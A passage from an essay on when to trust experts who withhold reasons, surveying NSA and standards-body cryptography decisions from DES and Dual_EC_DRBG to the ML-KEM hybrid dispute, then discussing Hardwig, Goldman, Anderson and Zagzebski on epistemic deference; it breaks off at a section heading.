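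Most of the missing evidence came later, the best of it from the NSA. In October 1976 Andrew Arenth, of the NSA's communications-security organisation, wrote the memorandum concluding that non-secret encryption was no longer a secret. According to Bomgardner, Arenth traced the method based on logarithms in a finite field to a top-secret paper that Williamson had written in 1974. The memorandum is another agency's record, made before Diffie and Hellman's scheme appeared in print. *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography* (2013), a blog post, points to a secret review from 1986, eleven years before the British announcement, that cites Ellis, Williamson and Cocks. The NSA also released copies of Ellis's memoir and of *The Authentication Problem* in response to a freedom-of-information request.

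In March 2016 GCHQ published scans of two reports that Ellis wrote in 1970, one on digital and one on analogue encryption. The digital report has "SECRET" stamped on its pages and opens with a summary that the 1997 version leaves out. Apart from that summary and small typing errors, the two texts agree almost word for word, so nobody had improved the argument in the later version. GCHQ also briefly posted a scan of Cocks's note. The scans alone can't prove when the documents were written, but together with the American records they make Field's worry much harder to sustain.

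The papers are also convincing because they are unflattering. Someone inventing a priority claim would be unlikely to have Williamson say he doubted the whole theory, to leave out signatures, or to credit the Americans with the knapsack. Diffie, who had the most to lose, accepted in 1999 that the British had found the idea independently. He had been hearing rumours since the early 1980s. When the papers appeared, Blaze remarked that he had heard people from the secret world use the term "non-secret encryption".

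GCHQ released scans of James Ellis's papers to accompany a speech at MIT by its director, Robert Hannigan, about backdoors in encryption. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* suggests that the aim may have been to reaffirm the agency's credentials on the subject. The papers show that GCHQ employed people who understood encryption very well, but they do not settle whether its views on backdoors are right. GCHQ also has an interest in the answer, because it reads other people's messages.

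### Did the NSA have it earlier?

Some Americans have claimed an even earlier secret discovery. Admiral Bobby Inman, who directed the NSA around 1980, said publicly that his agency had discovered public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman. Campbell puts the supposed discovery in the early 1970s, but *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Peterson, 2013) quotes the computer scientist Steven Bellovin as saying that Inman claimed a ten-year lead. Inman never produced any evidence.

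In 1962 President Kennedy signed a memorandum ordering locks on American nuclear weapons in NATO countries, so that nobody could fire one without authority. At a 1993 meeting, Jim Frazer, a retired senior NSA cryptographer, said that this memorandum was the basis for the agency's invention of public-key cryptography. Bellovin (2004) recounts in his slides that Gus Simmons, a weapons-laboratory cryptographer, agreed, although Simmons had said five minutes earlier that he himself learned of the idea from a magazine column.

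Researchers then obtained the memorandum and a partly blacked-out attachment by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. One surviving sentence says that the equipment would "certainly deter unauthorized use". Bellovin suspects that the word "deter" hints at public-key cryptography, which is good at producing signatures that prove afterwards who gave an order. People would hesitate to give an order if it could later be traced to them in this way. But a strong lock also deters people from trying to open it, and the released text doesn't describe two keys, one public and one private.

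Arenth's memorandum also counts against the claim. When the NSA assessed the damage from Diffie and Hellman's work in 1976, its specialist traced the method to Williamson. If the agency had been using public-key cryptography since the 1960s, the memorandum would have been the obvious place to mention it, unless the secret was so closely held that Arenth didn't know. Frazer may have been right, but for now his claim rests on his word, Simmons's agreement and one suggestive verb.

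## How have other unexplained decisions in cryptography turned out?

After DES, the NSA and other official bodies kept recommending cryptography without fully explaining it, and outsiders have since checked many of those recommendations. The NSA's unexplained correction to a hash function was sound, and its secret cipher Skipjack was too, as far as anyone knows. But a random-number generator that the NSA wrote almost certainly contained a backdoor. Two European radio ciphers had much shorter effective keys than their users thought, and the CIA secretly owned a Swiss firm that sold rigged cipher machines. Some other disputes are still open.

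### The correction to SHA

In 1993 NIST issued the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), an NSA-designed hash function that gives each message a 160-bit fingerprint. People who sign documents digitally usually sign the fingerprint. Anyone who can find a collision, meaning two messages with the same fingerprint, can therefore get a signature on a harmless contract and attach it to a different one. Finding a collision by trial and error takes about $2^{80}$ attempts.

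Two years later NIST changed the algorithm. It claimed in its notice to be correcting a technical weakness but gave no justification. Chabaud and Joux complained about this in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* in 1998. They had heard reports that the NSA had found a way to produce collisions faster than by brute force. The original is now called SHA-0 and the corrected version SHA-1.

The two versions differ in a single operation. Both take a block of sixteen 32-bit words and expand it to eighty words, one for each step of the scrambling that follows. In SHA-0, each new word is the XOR of four earlier ones:

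$$W_i = W_{i-3} \oplus W_{i-8} \oplus W_{i-14} \oplus W_{i-16}$$

SHA-1 does the same and then rotates the result by one bit.

Without the rotation, each bit of a new word depends only on bits in the same position in earlier words. The expansion therefore splits into 32 separate copies of one small process that turns 16 bits into 80, and a computer can list all 65,536 possible inputs. Chabaud and Joux's attack, which is related to differential cryptanalysis, flips one bit of one expanded word, then one bit in each of the next five words to cancel the disturbance before it spreads. The expansion must be able to produce all these flips, and only 128 of the 65,536 patterns allow that. The corrections also sometimes fail, because parts of the scrambling are nonlinear. With the best pattern Chabaud and Joux could find, the attack on SHA-0 takes about $2^{61}$ operations, half a million times fewer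 than trial and error.

The same method does not find collisions in SHA-1 any faster than brute-force search. Chabaud and Joux called this strong evidence that the change had made the algorithm more secure. They worked at a French military electronics centre, so they had no obvious reason to favour the NSA. Both versions of the algorithm are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

Researchers outside the NSA took only about three years to find an attack on SHA-0, though the NSA may have had a different one in mind. In *Collisions of SHA-0 and Reduced SHA-1* (2005), written with Biham and others, Joux himself claimed only that the 1998 attack "partially" explained the withdrawal of SHA-0. He had announced the first SHA-0 collision in August 2004, after about 80,000 hours of computing time. The NSA had fixed a real weakness, but SHA-1 did not last either. Researchers at Google and the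 Dutch institute CWI published a collision for it in 2017.

### Skipjack and the Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but still let police with legal authority listen. The chip used Skipjack, a cipher with an 80-bit key that the NSA had designed and classified as secret. Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that people immediately asked why anyone should trust an unpublished algorithm from the NSA.

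This time the government offered a review that the critics of DES never got, in which outside experts with security clearances could see the secret design and report publicly on it. NIST asked eleven experts and five accepted, including Walter Tuchman, who had once had to tell a workshop that he couldn't discuss the DES S-boxes.

*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes the review panel's three-day meeting in June, at which Skipjack's designer explained the algorithm and the reason for each feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team went through the team's attempts to break it. Dorothy Denning then ran statistical tests on a Cray computer at the NSA, some of them prompted by suggestions from Martin Hellman, and examined the cipher's resistance to differential cryptanalysis. The panel reported on 28 July that there was no significant risk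 of a shortcut attack, and that Skipjack would stay strong even if the algorithm became public.

The reviewers acknowledged the limits of their work. A full evaluation would have taken many man-years, so they mostly reviewed the NSA's own process. NSA staff helped to program and run the tests. Randomness tests would probably not have exposed a carefully hidden weakness, so much of the reviewers' confidence came from what the NSA told them.

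The panel also judged that nobody would break Skipjack by brute force for 30 to 40 years. Its key is 24 bits longer than that of DES, so if the cost of computing halves every eighteen months, it would take $24 \times 1.5 = 36$ years for breaking Skipjack to cost as little as breaking DES did at the time of the review. The reviewers used DES as their benchmark because nobody had shown that they could break it. A machine broke DES five years later, in 1998, but one that tried keys at the same speed would need about 100,000 years to break Skipjack.

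The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, after the government had given up on Clipper. Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov soon published an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds. The margin is thin, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. The panel's verdict has held up through more than 25 years of public scrutiny, which is better evidence for it than the panel's own few weeks of work.

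Clipper had a flaw in a part of the system that the panel had not yet judged. To let the police listen, each chip sent a 128-bit packet called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF) before the encrypted call. The LEAF contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit key for that call in encrypted form, and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid LEAF. But it didn't have the sending chip's own key, so it could only test the checksum and could not check whether the encrypted call key was genuine.

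Blaze, then at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, realised that a user could feed random LEAFs to his own chip until one passed, because a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. The user could then have a conversation under Skipjack that the police could not decrypt, because the LEAF he sent contained no usable key. Blaze found this in 1994 by experimenting with a related card from the NSA, which had agreed to let him publish whatever he found.

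NIST replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the trick did nothing to weaken users' privacy and took too long for telephone calls. Blaze estimated that it added 28 minutes to the start of a call. NIST also said that government researchers had known a determined user could defeat the police access and had accepted this. NIST was right about privacy, but police access was the reason the government wanted Clipper. Brickell and colleagues had left the LEAF and the rest of the system for a later report, so their approval of Skipjack did not extend to Clipper as a whole.

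### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs numbers that nobody else can guess, mostly for making keys. It usually starts with a small amount of true randomness and stretches it with a pseudorandom generator. The generator keeps a secret internal state. At each step it uses the state to produce an output and then replaces the state with a new one. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later output. Some outputs travel over the network in the open, so it must be infeasible to work back from an output to the state.

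In June 2006 NIST standardised four random number generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had supplied. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together. It is easy to calculate $sP$, the sum of $s$ copies of the point $P$, but hard to recover $s$ from $P$ and $sP$. The standard fixed two points, $P$ and $Q$. When the state is $s$, the generator outputs most of the $x$-coordinate of $sQ$, and its next state is the $x$-coordinate of $sP$.

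Suppose someone knows a number $d$ for which $P = dQ$. He can see the output, reconstruct the point $sQ$ from it, and multiply by $d$:

$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP$$

This gives him the next state, and with it everything the generator will produce from then on.

Williamson's arithmetic with powers works the same way and is easier to do by hand. Suppose we take remainders mod 11, with $Q = 2$ and $P = 8$. The secret number is 3, because $8 = 2^3$. If the state is 6, the output is $2^6 \equiv 9$ and the next state is $8^6 \equiv 3$. An eavesdropper who sees the 9 and knows the secret number can calculate the next state, $9^3 = 729 \equiv 3$, and so knows that the next output will be $2^3 = 8$. The real generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, which he also has to guess, but that takes at most 65,536 attempts.

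Whoever chose $P$ and $Q$ could easily have chosen them so as to know $d$, and no outsider can tell whether they did. The DES S-boxes were different, because people could test them once they knew the right attack. Only knowing how the points were chosen could reassure users, for instance if $Q$ had come from a public procedure that gave nobody control over the result.

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, found that NIST had a hint of the problem almost two years before it issued the standard. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a workshop, where $Q$ came from. Johnson answered that $Q$ was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected generating $Q$ in a more neutral way and had not allowed him to discuss that publicly. The private key is the $d$ used in the attack, or gives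 it immediately. Ten years later Kelsey wrote that he hadn't understood why the answer mattered. In a draft of the standard he had marked the passage on Dual_EC with "here's the limit of my competence" and asked for help from, among others, "the NSA guys".

When others raised the danger in the standards committee, the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own points but recommended against doing so, and only products that used the NSA's points could pass official validation.

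Outsiders had several reasons to be suspicious. Dual_EC was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, showed that its output was biased, which would be a flaw in any generator. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft gave a short conference talk on the possible backdoor. Schneier advised people not to use Dual_EC under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence anyone had the secret numbers, and it kept the generator in the standard.

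Most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use Dual_EC. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden. According to the *Times*, the documents appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness, had written the standard, and had privately called its promotion abroad "a challenge in finesse". That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default generator in one of its products. NIST advised against using Dual_EC as soon as the first reports appeared. NIST (2014) removed it from a draft revision of the standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence, and confirmed the removal in the final version a year later.

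Nobody outside the NSA has ever shown that they know $d$, so the proof is incomplete. To test whether the backdoor would work in practice, Bernstein and colleagues put their own points into real software and attacked it. With 16 processors, they recovered the state within a few seconds for one of RSA Security's libraries and in about three hours for the hardest case in Microsoft's.

The NSA's defenders have not offered a good alternative explanation. Richard George, who was technical director of its defensive branch, said in 2014 that the agency wanted Dual_EC for its own use and expected everyone else to avoid something so slow and ugly. That is hard to reconcile with paying a company to make it the default. When Michael Wertheimer, a former director of research at the NSA, defended the agency in a mathematical journal, a group of cryptographers replied in Notices of the AMS (2015) that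 he had never directly denied the backdoor. The mathematics, the emails and the leaked documents together make an innocent explanation unlikely.

The backdoor was also dangerous to Americans. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. The firewalls used Dual_EC, and researchers found that someone had replaced the point $Q$ in 2012. Whoever made the change could presumably read traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect.

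### Rigged machines and shortened keys

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, many of which chose it because Switzerland was neutral. In February 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The NSA helped design the company's machines so that its owners could read customers' messages. According to the *Post*, the weaknesses were meant to escape detection by ordinary statistical tests and to look like human error if anyone noticed them.

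The *Baltimore Sun* had reported in 1995 that the NSA rigged Crypto AG's machines, but the company denied it and kept many of its customers. The later reports drew on internal CIA and German histories, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the main facts in November 2020. The conclusion is therefore about as firm as it could be, but it came fifty years after the company's purchase, when the CIA had already sold its interest.

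The other two weak ciphers came from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which also kept the algorithms themselves secret. GEA-1, from 1998, encrypted data on early mobile internet connections. TEA1, from the mid-1990s, is part of TETRA, a radio system that police forces, ports and power companies use in many countries.

GEA-1 has a 64-bit key, but in 2021 Christof Beierle and colleagues published an attack that took only about $2^{40}$ steps, using a copy of the algorithm from an anonymous source. The cipher loads its key into three registers of 31, 32 and 33 bits and XORs their outputs. The 31-bit and 33-bit registers could together start in $2^{64}$ combinations, but the loading procedure produces only $2^{40}$ of them. An attacker who knows a little of the message can make a table of the $2^{32}$ possible outputs of the 32-bit register, then try the $2^{40}$ combinations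 and look for a match. Beierle and colleagues tested random registers of the same kind and found none with nearly so few combinations, so they concluded that the designers had weakened the cipher deliberately. ETSI more or less agreed, and told journalists that export rules had limited the cipher's strength.

TEA1's key has 80 bits, but an early step in the cipher compresses it to 32. Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, extracted the algorithm from a Motorola radio and disclosed the compression in July 2023. An ordinary computer can find the key in about a minute. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired ETSI's committee on TETRA, told the journalist Kim Zetter that this was not a backdoor, because the cipher had to be weak enough to export. He also thought 32 bits had offered reasonable security at the time. That is hard to accept, because the DES-breaking machine of 1998 could have tried every 32-bit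 key in well under a second.

Whether these count as backdoors depends partly on how the word is defined. Anyone who found the weakness in ETSI's TEA1 could exploit it, whereas exploiting Dual_EC's requires knowing $d$. But TEA1's users thought they had an 80-bit key. The DES standard stated its short key length openly, so Hellman could criticize it in 1976. TEA1's users didn't learn for more than twenty-five years that their effective key was much shorter than DES's. ETSI has since published the TETRA algorithms.

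### The NIST curves

Nobody has found anything wrong with the elliptic curves that NIST has recommended since around 2000, but nobody has explained them either. The NSA chose them, and they protect a large share of internet connections. The main ones have the form

$$y^2 = x^3 - 3x + b$$

with all the arithmetic done modulo a large prime. To show that it had not picked a convenient $b$, the NSA took a number called a seed, put it through SHA-1, and derived $b$ from the result. Anyone can repeat the calculation. Since SHA-1 scrambles its input, the NSA could not have started from the $b$ it wanted and worked back to a seed.

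But the seeds are long numbers with no stated origin, and the NSA could have tried a great many of them. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analyses how much work this would take for an attacker who knows of a weakness that the public doesn't. If one acceptable curve in a million had the weakness, the attacker would have to go through about a million acceptable curves to find a weak one, and could then publish its seed, which would still pass the public's check.

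The blog post *The NSA, NIST and the AMS* covers an outside review of NIST's standards after the Dual_EC affair. In that review, Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, recommended changing a signature standard because of these unexplained curves. In October 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a prize of about $12,000 to anyone who could recover the inputs behind the seeds. People who had worked with Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who generated the seeds, remembered that he had hashed English sentences, perhaps jokes about deserving a pay rise, and later forgot which ones. Finding the sentences would make sabotage much less likely but wouldn't rule it out, because a saboteur could have tried many variations of a sentence.

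There are decent reasons to think the curves are fine. Kostyuk and Landau, in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, note that the known kinds of weak curve are easy to test for. A sabotaged curve would therefore have to belong to an unknown kind, common enough for the NSA to find by searching, that nobody else has noticed in more than 25 years. The NSA also approved one of the curves for protecting American top-secret information, so planting a weakness there would have meant risking that a foreign mathematician would find it. Still, outsiders took about sixteen years to catch up with differential cryptanalysis, so the lack of a known weakness after all this time is only partial evidence that the curves are safe.

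### Simon and Speck

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two small, fast ciphers for cheap devices, and it asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt them. The algorithms were public, but the first paper on them gave little account of how the designers had chosen the details or what attacks they had tried. People had made the same complaint about DES. The timing was also bad, because newspapers reported in September 2013 that the NSA had weakened encryption standards.

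Reuters reported in September 2017 that experts from several allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, suspected the NSA of promoting two ciphers, Simon and Speck, that it knew how to break. By then the NSA's designers had published notes explaining their design, and the agency had offered to drop the weaker versions. Opponents thought the explanations were late and incomplete. ISO's committee on cryptography dropped the proposal to standardize the ciphers in April 2018, though another part of ISO adopted both for radio tags later that year.

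Researchers have broken versions of Simon and Speck with fewer rounds, which is normal, but have published no practical attack on the full ciphers. The delegates may therefore have turned down two good designs. They had no way to know, and they lost little by refusing because other ciphers were available. Their refusal reflects the NSA's reputation after 2013 far more than the quality of the ciphers.

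### Open competitions and the post-quantum dispute

NIST had already tried to avoid arguments of this kind when it replaced DES. In January 1997 it announced plans for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) and asked the public how to choose one. Fifteen teams from several countries submitted ciphers. Each team had to explain its design, and its rivals had good reason to look for flaws. Attacks broke some of the ciphers within months. NIST held three public conferences, cut the list to five, and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Schneier praised the process even though his own cipher lost.

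An open contest removes most of the need to trust hidden reasons, but NIST did not always hold one. Dual_EC entered a NIST standard less than five years after AES did. Kostyuk and Landau find that NIST still regained most cryptographers' trust fairly quickly. They point to its later work on post-quantum cryptography, public-key methods that should resist attacks by quantum computers.

A large enough quantum computer would break RSA, the Diffie–Hellman exchange and the elliptic-curve methods that most websites now use. An eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it once such a machine exists. In August 2024, after a years-long open competition, NIST standardised ML-KEM to replace these methods for key exchange. It relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

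Websites can use ML-KEM alone or combine it with an elliptic-curve exchange in a hybrid. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, explains that a properly built hybrid stays secure as long as either part does. Hybrids are already common. Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, reported in April 2026 that post-quantum cryptography protected more than two-thirds of the human traffic it received over TLS, the protocol that secures web connections.

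The NSA requires the strongest version of ML-KEM for American national-security systems and does not ask for a second scheme alongside it. The dispute is over whether the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, should publish a specification for using ML-KEM alone. One of its TLS group's three chairs wrote a draft in 2024, and the other two later declared that the group had reached consensus to adopt it.

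Daniel Bernstein, who had helped investigate Dual_EC, objected. In *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), he argued that the chairs had broken procedure and reached the wrong conclusion. He took the complaint to the IETF's steering group in *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus* (2026). On his blog, cr.yp.to (2026), he compares the elliptic-curve half of a hybrid to a seatbelt. He points out that several post-quantum schemes have already failed and that the NSA gives no figures to support its arguments about the cost of hybrids. By April his language was harsher, and in a further complaint on cr.yp.to he accused the agency of trying to buy the IETF's endorsement of weakened cryptography.

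Supporters of the draft see it as much more modest. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, replied to the critics that the document would be informational and would carry a label showing that the IETF did not recommend the option. It would give people who had chosen ML-KEM alone a stable description of how to use it. Others in the group argue that very small devices may not have room for two schemes. The draft was also written to prepare for the end of hybrids, because once quantum computers can break elliptic curves, the elliptic-curve part of a hybrid will add work and little security.

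The group was still divided in the summer of 2026. In July, Andrew Lee wrote in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that an earlier call had gone 22 to 21 against publication, that the chairs had not published the count, and that a third call would end on 8 July. Lee was campaigning against the draft, so this is one side's tally. The IETF is supposed to decide by rough consensus instead of majority vote, and a split that close would not be a consensus. Bernstein was still pursuing the matter on 14 August, when he posted *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026).

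The comparison with Dual_EC is weaker than critics sometimes suggest. ML-KEM was designed by a mostly European team of academics, not by the NSA, and every user generates its main public constants afresh, so there is no fixed $Q$ that someone could have chosen. A weakness in it would have to be a mathematical discovery that Russia or China could also make, which would put American secrets at risk. The NSA could sincerely have more confidence in lattices than outsiders do. It has also told organisations to turn on post-quantum settings for TLS, and the methods it pointed them to are hybrids, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*.

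But the critics' case for hybrids doesn't depend on a conspiracy. iTnews also reports that Anthropic, an AI company, had just disclosed mathematical results that raise theoretical questions about the family of lattices behind ML-KEM. An independent panel of cryptographers judged that the attack fell far short of breaking the standard. That is reassuring about ML-KEM today, but such news also makes people want a second layer of protection. A hybrid provides one, and people don't have to work out what the NSA knows to benefit from it. On the public evidence, a hybrid is the better choice for ordinary websites. Reasonable people differ on the narrower question of whether the IETF should also describe the alternative.

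### What the record cannot show

The delay in the table is the time from the recommendation (for Crypto AG, the purchase) to the evidence that largely settled the question.

| Case | What was withheld | What settled it | Delay | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES S-boxes | Design criteria | Published attack, then the criteria | 15 to 19 years | Sound, though the key was short |
| SHA-0 to SHA-1 | The weakness in SHA-0 | Chabaud and Joux's attack | 3 years | Sound; SHA-1 failed later |
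| Skipjack | The whole cipher | Declassification | 5 years | Largely sound, with a thin margin |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Origin of $P$ and $Q$ | Leaked documents, after a warning in 2007 | 7 years | Almost certainly a backdoor |
| Crypto AG | Ownership and rigging | Leaked internal histories | 50 years | Backdoors, confirmed |
| GEA-1 | The cipher and its real strength | Outside analysis | 23 years | Deliberately weak |
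| TEA1 | The cipher and its real strength | Reverse engineering | Over 25 years | Deliberately weak |
| NIST curves | Origin of the seeds | Nothing yet | Over 25 years so far | Open; no weakness known |
| Simon and Speck | Much of the design reasoning, at first | Nothing yet | 13 years so far | Open; no practical attack known |
| ML-KEM without a hybrid | Full grounds for the NSA's confidence | Nothing yet | Continuing | Open |

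The seven cases in the table are here because they became famous, usually because somebody had been suspicious and turned out to be strikingly right or wrong. Agencies and standards bodies have made many routine choices without explaining them, and nobody has written a history of those. The table's three sound decisions out of seven therefore don't show how often unexplained decisions are sound.

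The table may also undercount bad decisions, because weaknesses that nobody has found are either missing or listed as open cases. Bad decisions seem to take longer to confirm than sound ones. At the end of 1998, the table would have shown three sound decisions and no confirmed bad ones, and the newspaper reports about Crypto AG would have been the only serious warning. All four bad verdicts have come since 2013, though three of the four weaknesses already existed in 1998.

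A separate score for each organisation would not help much either, because the NSA was behind both Dual_EC and the correction to SHA. Trusting the agency's defensive side but not its codebreakers has a similar problem, because Richard George, who says he asked for Dual_EC to go into the standard, worked on the defensive side.

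## When does an expert who withholds reasons deserve to be believed?

Outsiders can conclude little from the NSA's name on an unexplained recommendation, so they need other evidence. An expert who withholds reasons deserves belief when outsiders can see something that would probably have looked different if his claim were false. In 1977 the public had a little evidence of this kind about DES, and it pointed more towards a deliberately short key than towards a backdoor. Cryptographers have since invented ways to supply such evidence without revealing the secret, and Google used one in 2026.

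### Believing, acting and giving up inquiry

Deferring to an expert can mean believing their claims, following their recommendations, or leaving the subject to them. A person can reasonably do one of these and refuse the others.

A bank in 1978 could buy DES chips without believing the NSA's certificate. It needed some cipher, and its main enemies were thieves who could not afford a key-search machine. A foreign ministry with the same opinion of DES should have avoided it, because its enemies might include the NSA. The sensible choice depends on how likely the advice is to be good, what the alternatives are, and who gains if the advice is bad. Sometimes people can make the expert's honesty almost irrelevant, as websites do when they use a hybrid of post-quantum and older cryptography.

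Leaving the subject to the expert is the most dangerous of the three if he is wrong, because nobody else is looking for the mistake. It has a drawback even if he is right. The public got its first good evidence that the S-boxes were strong from Biham and Shamir, who were attacking a cipher the NSA had already certified. If every outsider had accepted the certification and stopped studying DES, the NSA's reputation over the cipher would be worse today.

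### Hardwig on epistemic dependence

Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it is often rational to believe a claim without having any evidence for it. A layman can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for the claim, because he has good reasons to think she has done the inquiry it requires. His reasons add nothing to the case for the claim itself. He may also rely on someone who vouches for the expert, but the chain of trust has to end with a person who has the evidence.

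Physicists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 99-author paper on short-lived particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 man-years collecting the data, and many of the authors could not have said how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. He concludes that either people can know things by relying on others, or only the group as a whole knows the result. A layman who insisted on thinking everything through for himself would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. The layman may raise objections, but he should normally let the expert decide whether they are any good.

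Hardwig allows that a layman can rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He says these failings matter less between experts, who can test each other's arguments and will notice when a colleague is biased.

Hardwig's layman can't assess the evidence because he lacks the training or the time, but other people can assess it for him. Secrecy removes that protection. Martin Hellman had the training and the time, but not the documents. Withholding the design criteria put the best critics outside the NSA in the position of laymen, and the agency also had an obvious stake in the answer. Hardwig's argument therefore gives a bank manager good reason to defer to cryptographers who publish, but much less reason to defer to the NSA on DES.

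### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Hardwig calls a layman's trust in experts at least partly blind. Goldman (2001) thinks it need not be. His *Experts* lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between two rival experts. The table applies them to DES.

| Source of evidence | What survives secrecy | DES in 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Arguments about whatever is public | Both sides could argue about the key, but only the critics could argue freely about the S-boxes |
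| Agreement of other experts | Little, because few of them can check | NBS relied on the NSA, and IBM's consultants published nothing |
| Appraisals of expertise, including credentials | Nearly all | Almost everyone accepted that the NSA knew the most |
| Interests and biases | Nearly all | The NSA read foreign traffic, and IBM had a product to sell |
| Track record | Little, because successes and failures are secret too | The public had few earlier cases to examine |

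A novice who can't follow the arguments may notice that one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman counts answering objections as a sign of expertise, though an unreliable one, since a practised debater can look better informed than he is. It is even less reliable when one side has promised to keep quiet, because Walter Tuchman, for example, would have looked evasive at the workshop no matter how good IBM's analysis was.

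Goldman's treatment of agreement is the most useful part for judging official endorsements. Let $H$ be the claim that the S-boxes are sound. If expert $X$ endorses it, the novice should multiply the odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X \text{ endorses} \mid H)}{P(X \text{ endorses} \mid \text{not } H)}$$

If a second expert, $Y$, then agrees, he should multiply the odds again by

$$\frac{P(Y \text{ endorses} \mid X \text{ endorses}, H)}{P(Y \text{ endorses} \mid X \text{ endorses}, \text{not } H)}$$

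If $Y$ is just as likely to agree with $X$ when $X$ is wrong as when $X$ is right, the second fraction is 1 and $Y$'s agreement adds no evidence. This is true of disciples who believe whatever their guru says, however many of them there are. It is also true of someone who agrees with $X$ only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same for true and false claims.

An agency that had rigged a cipher would presumably certify it as readily as a sound one. The NSA's certificate therefore left the odds of a backdoor about the same, and NBS, which had little expertise of its own, could not add evidence by repeating it. If an independent analyst would endorse 90% of sound ciphers but only 30% of rigged ones, that analyst's endorsement would triple the odds that a cipher was sound, raising a 50% probability to 75%.

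A novice can discover an expert's interests more easily than most things. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of papers funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. This difference could have arisen without the researchers lying. Similarly, an NSA official could have sincerely thought that 56-bit keys were long enough, but a codebreaking agency would want the public to believe this whether or not it was true.

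Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence for whether to believe them. His example is an eclipse predicted for 2130 in Santa Fe. Only an astronomer can check the prediction now, but anyone there can check it on the day. He also says an expert is unlikely to succeed by luck on a question with a great many possible answers. The S-box designers are very unlikely to have succeeded by luck, because so few possible tables satisfy their rules.

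But this record shows the NSA's skill, which nobody doubted. A competent saboteur needs the same skill, and whoever designed Dual_EC had it. The public needed a record of the NSA's candour, but an agency that keeps its secrets well also hides most of its lapses in candour for decades.

### Anderson and Zagzebski

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful about laypeople. In a 2011 article on scientific testimony, she argues that someone with an ordinary education and web access can usually judge whether a speaker is an expert, is honest, and answers to other experts. Her main example is global warming. She counts it against a scientist if he refuses without good reason to share his data or explain his methods.

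The NSA had a good reason for its secrecy, which was to protect differential cryptanalysis, but outsiders could not check that reason without learning the secret. The agency's record was mixed on the tests outsiders could apply. It answered Lexar's paper page by page, as a responsible expert would, but neither it nor IBM told the 1976 workshop that the agency had pressed for a shorter key. Anderson's method works well when most of the evidence is public and laypeople only have to find it. DES was harder to judge because the most important evidence was secret.

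In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski asks for more deference than Hardwig does. She holds that when people conscientiously judge that an authority is more likely than they are to get the answer right, they should let the authority's belief replace their own reasons on the question rather than weigh it alongside them.

Arithmetic gives some support to deferring to the authority. Suppose the authority is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and the layperson about 70%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 34 questions in every 100. The authority is right about 27 of these and the layperson about 7. If the layperson overrules the authority whenever she feels sure, she will usually make things worse, unless her confidence is a very good guide to when she is right.

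Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who has set aside her own reasons has no way to notice when an authority has gone badly wrong. Christoph Jäger points out that people also want to understand a subject, and that replacing their reasons with someone else's conclusion doesn't help them do that. Zagzebski could answer Lackey that a layperson must still choose the authority herself, and can stop treating someone as an authority if she sees grounds to.

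Lackey has the better argument about DES. The NSA was far more likely than any outsider to be right about the S-boxes. But the cost of searching for a key was a matter of arithmetic and the price of chips, and on that question Hellman had good reasons of his own that he would have been foolish to discard. The 27 to 7 advantage also depends on the authority saying what she believes. The public had access only to the NSA's statements and could not assume that they matched its beliefs.

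### A calculation for an outsider in 1977

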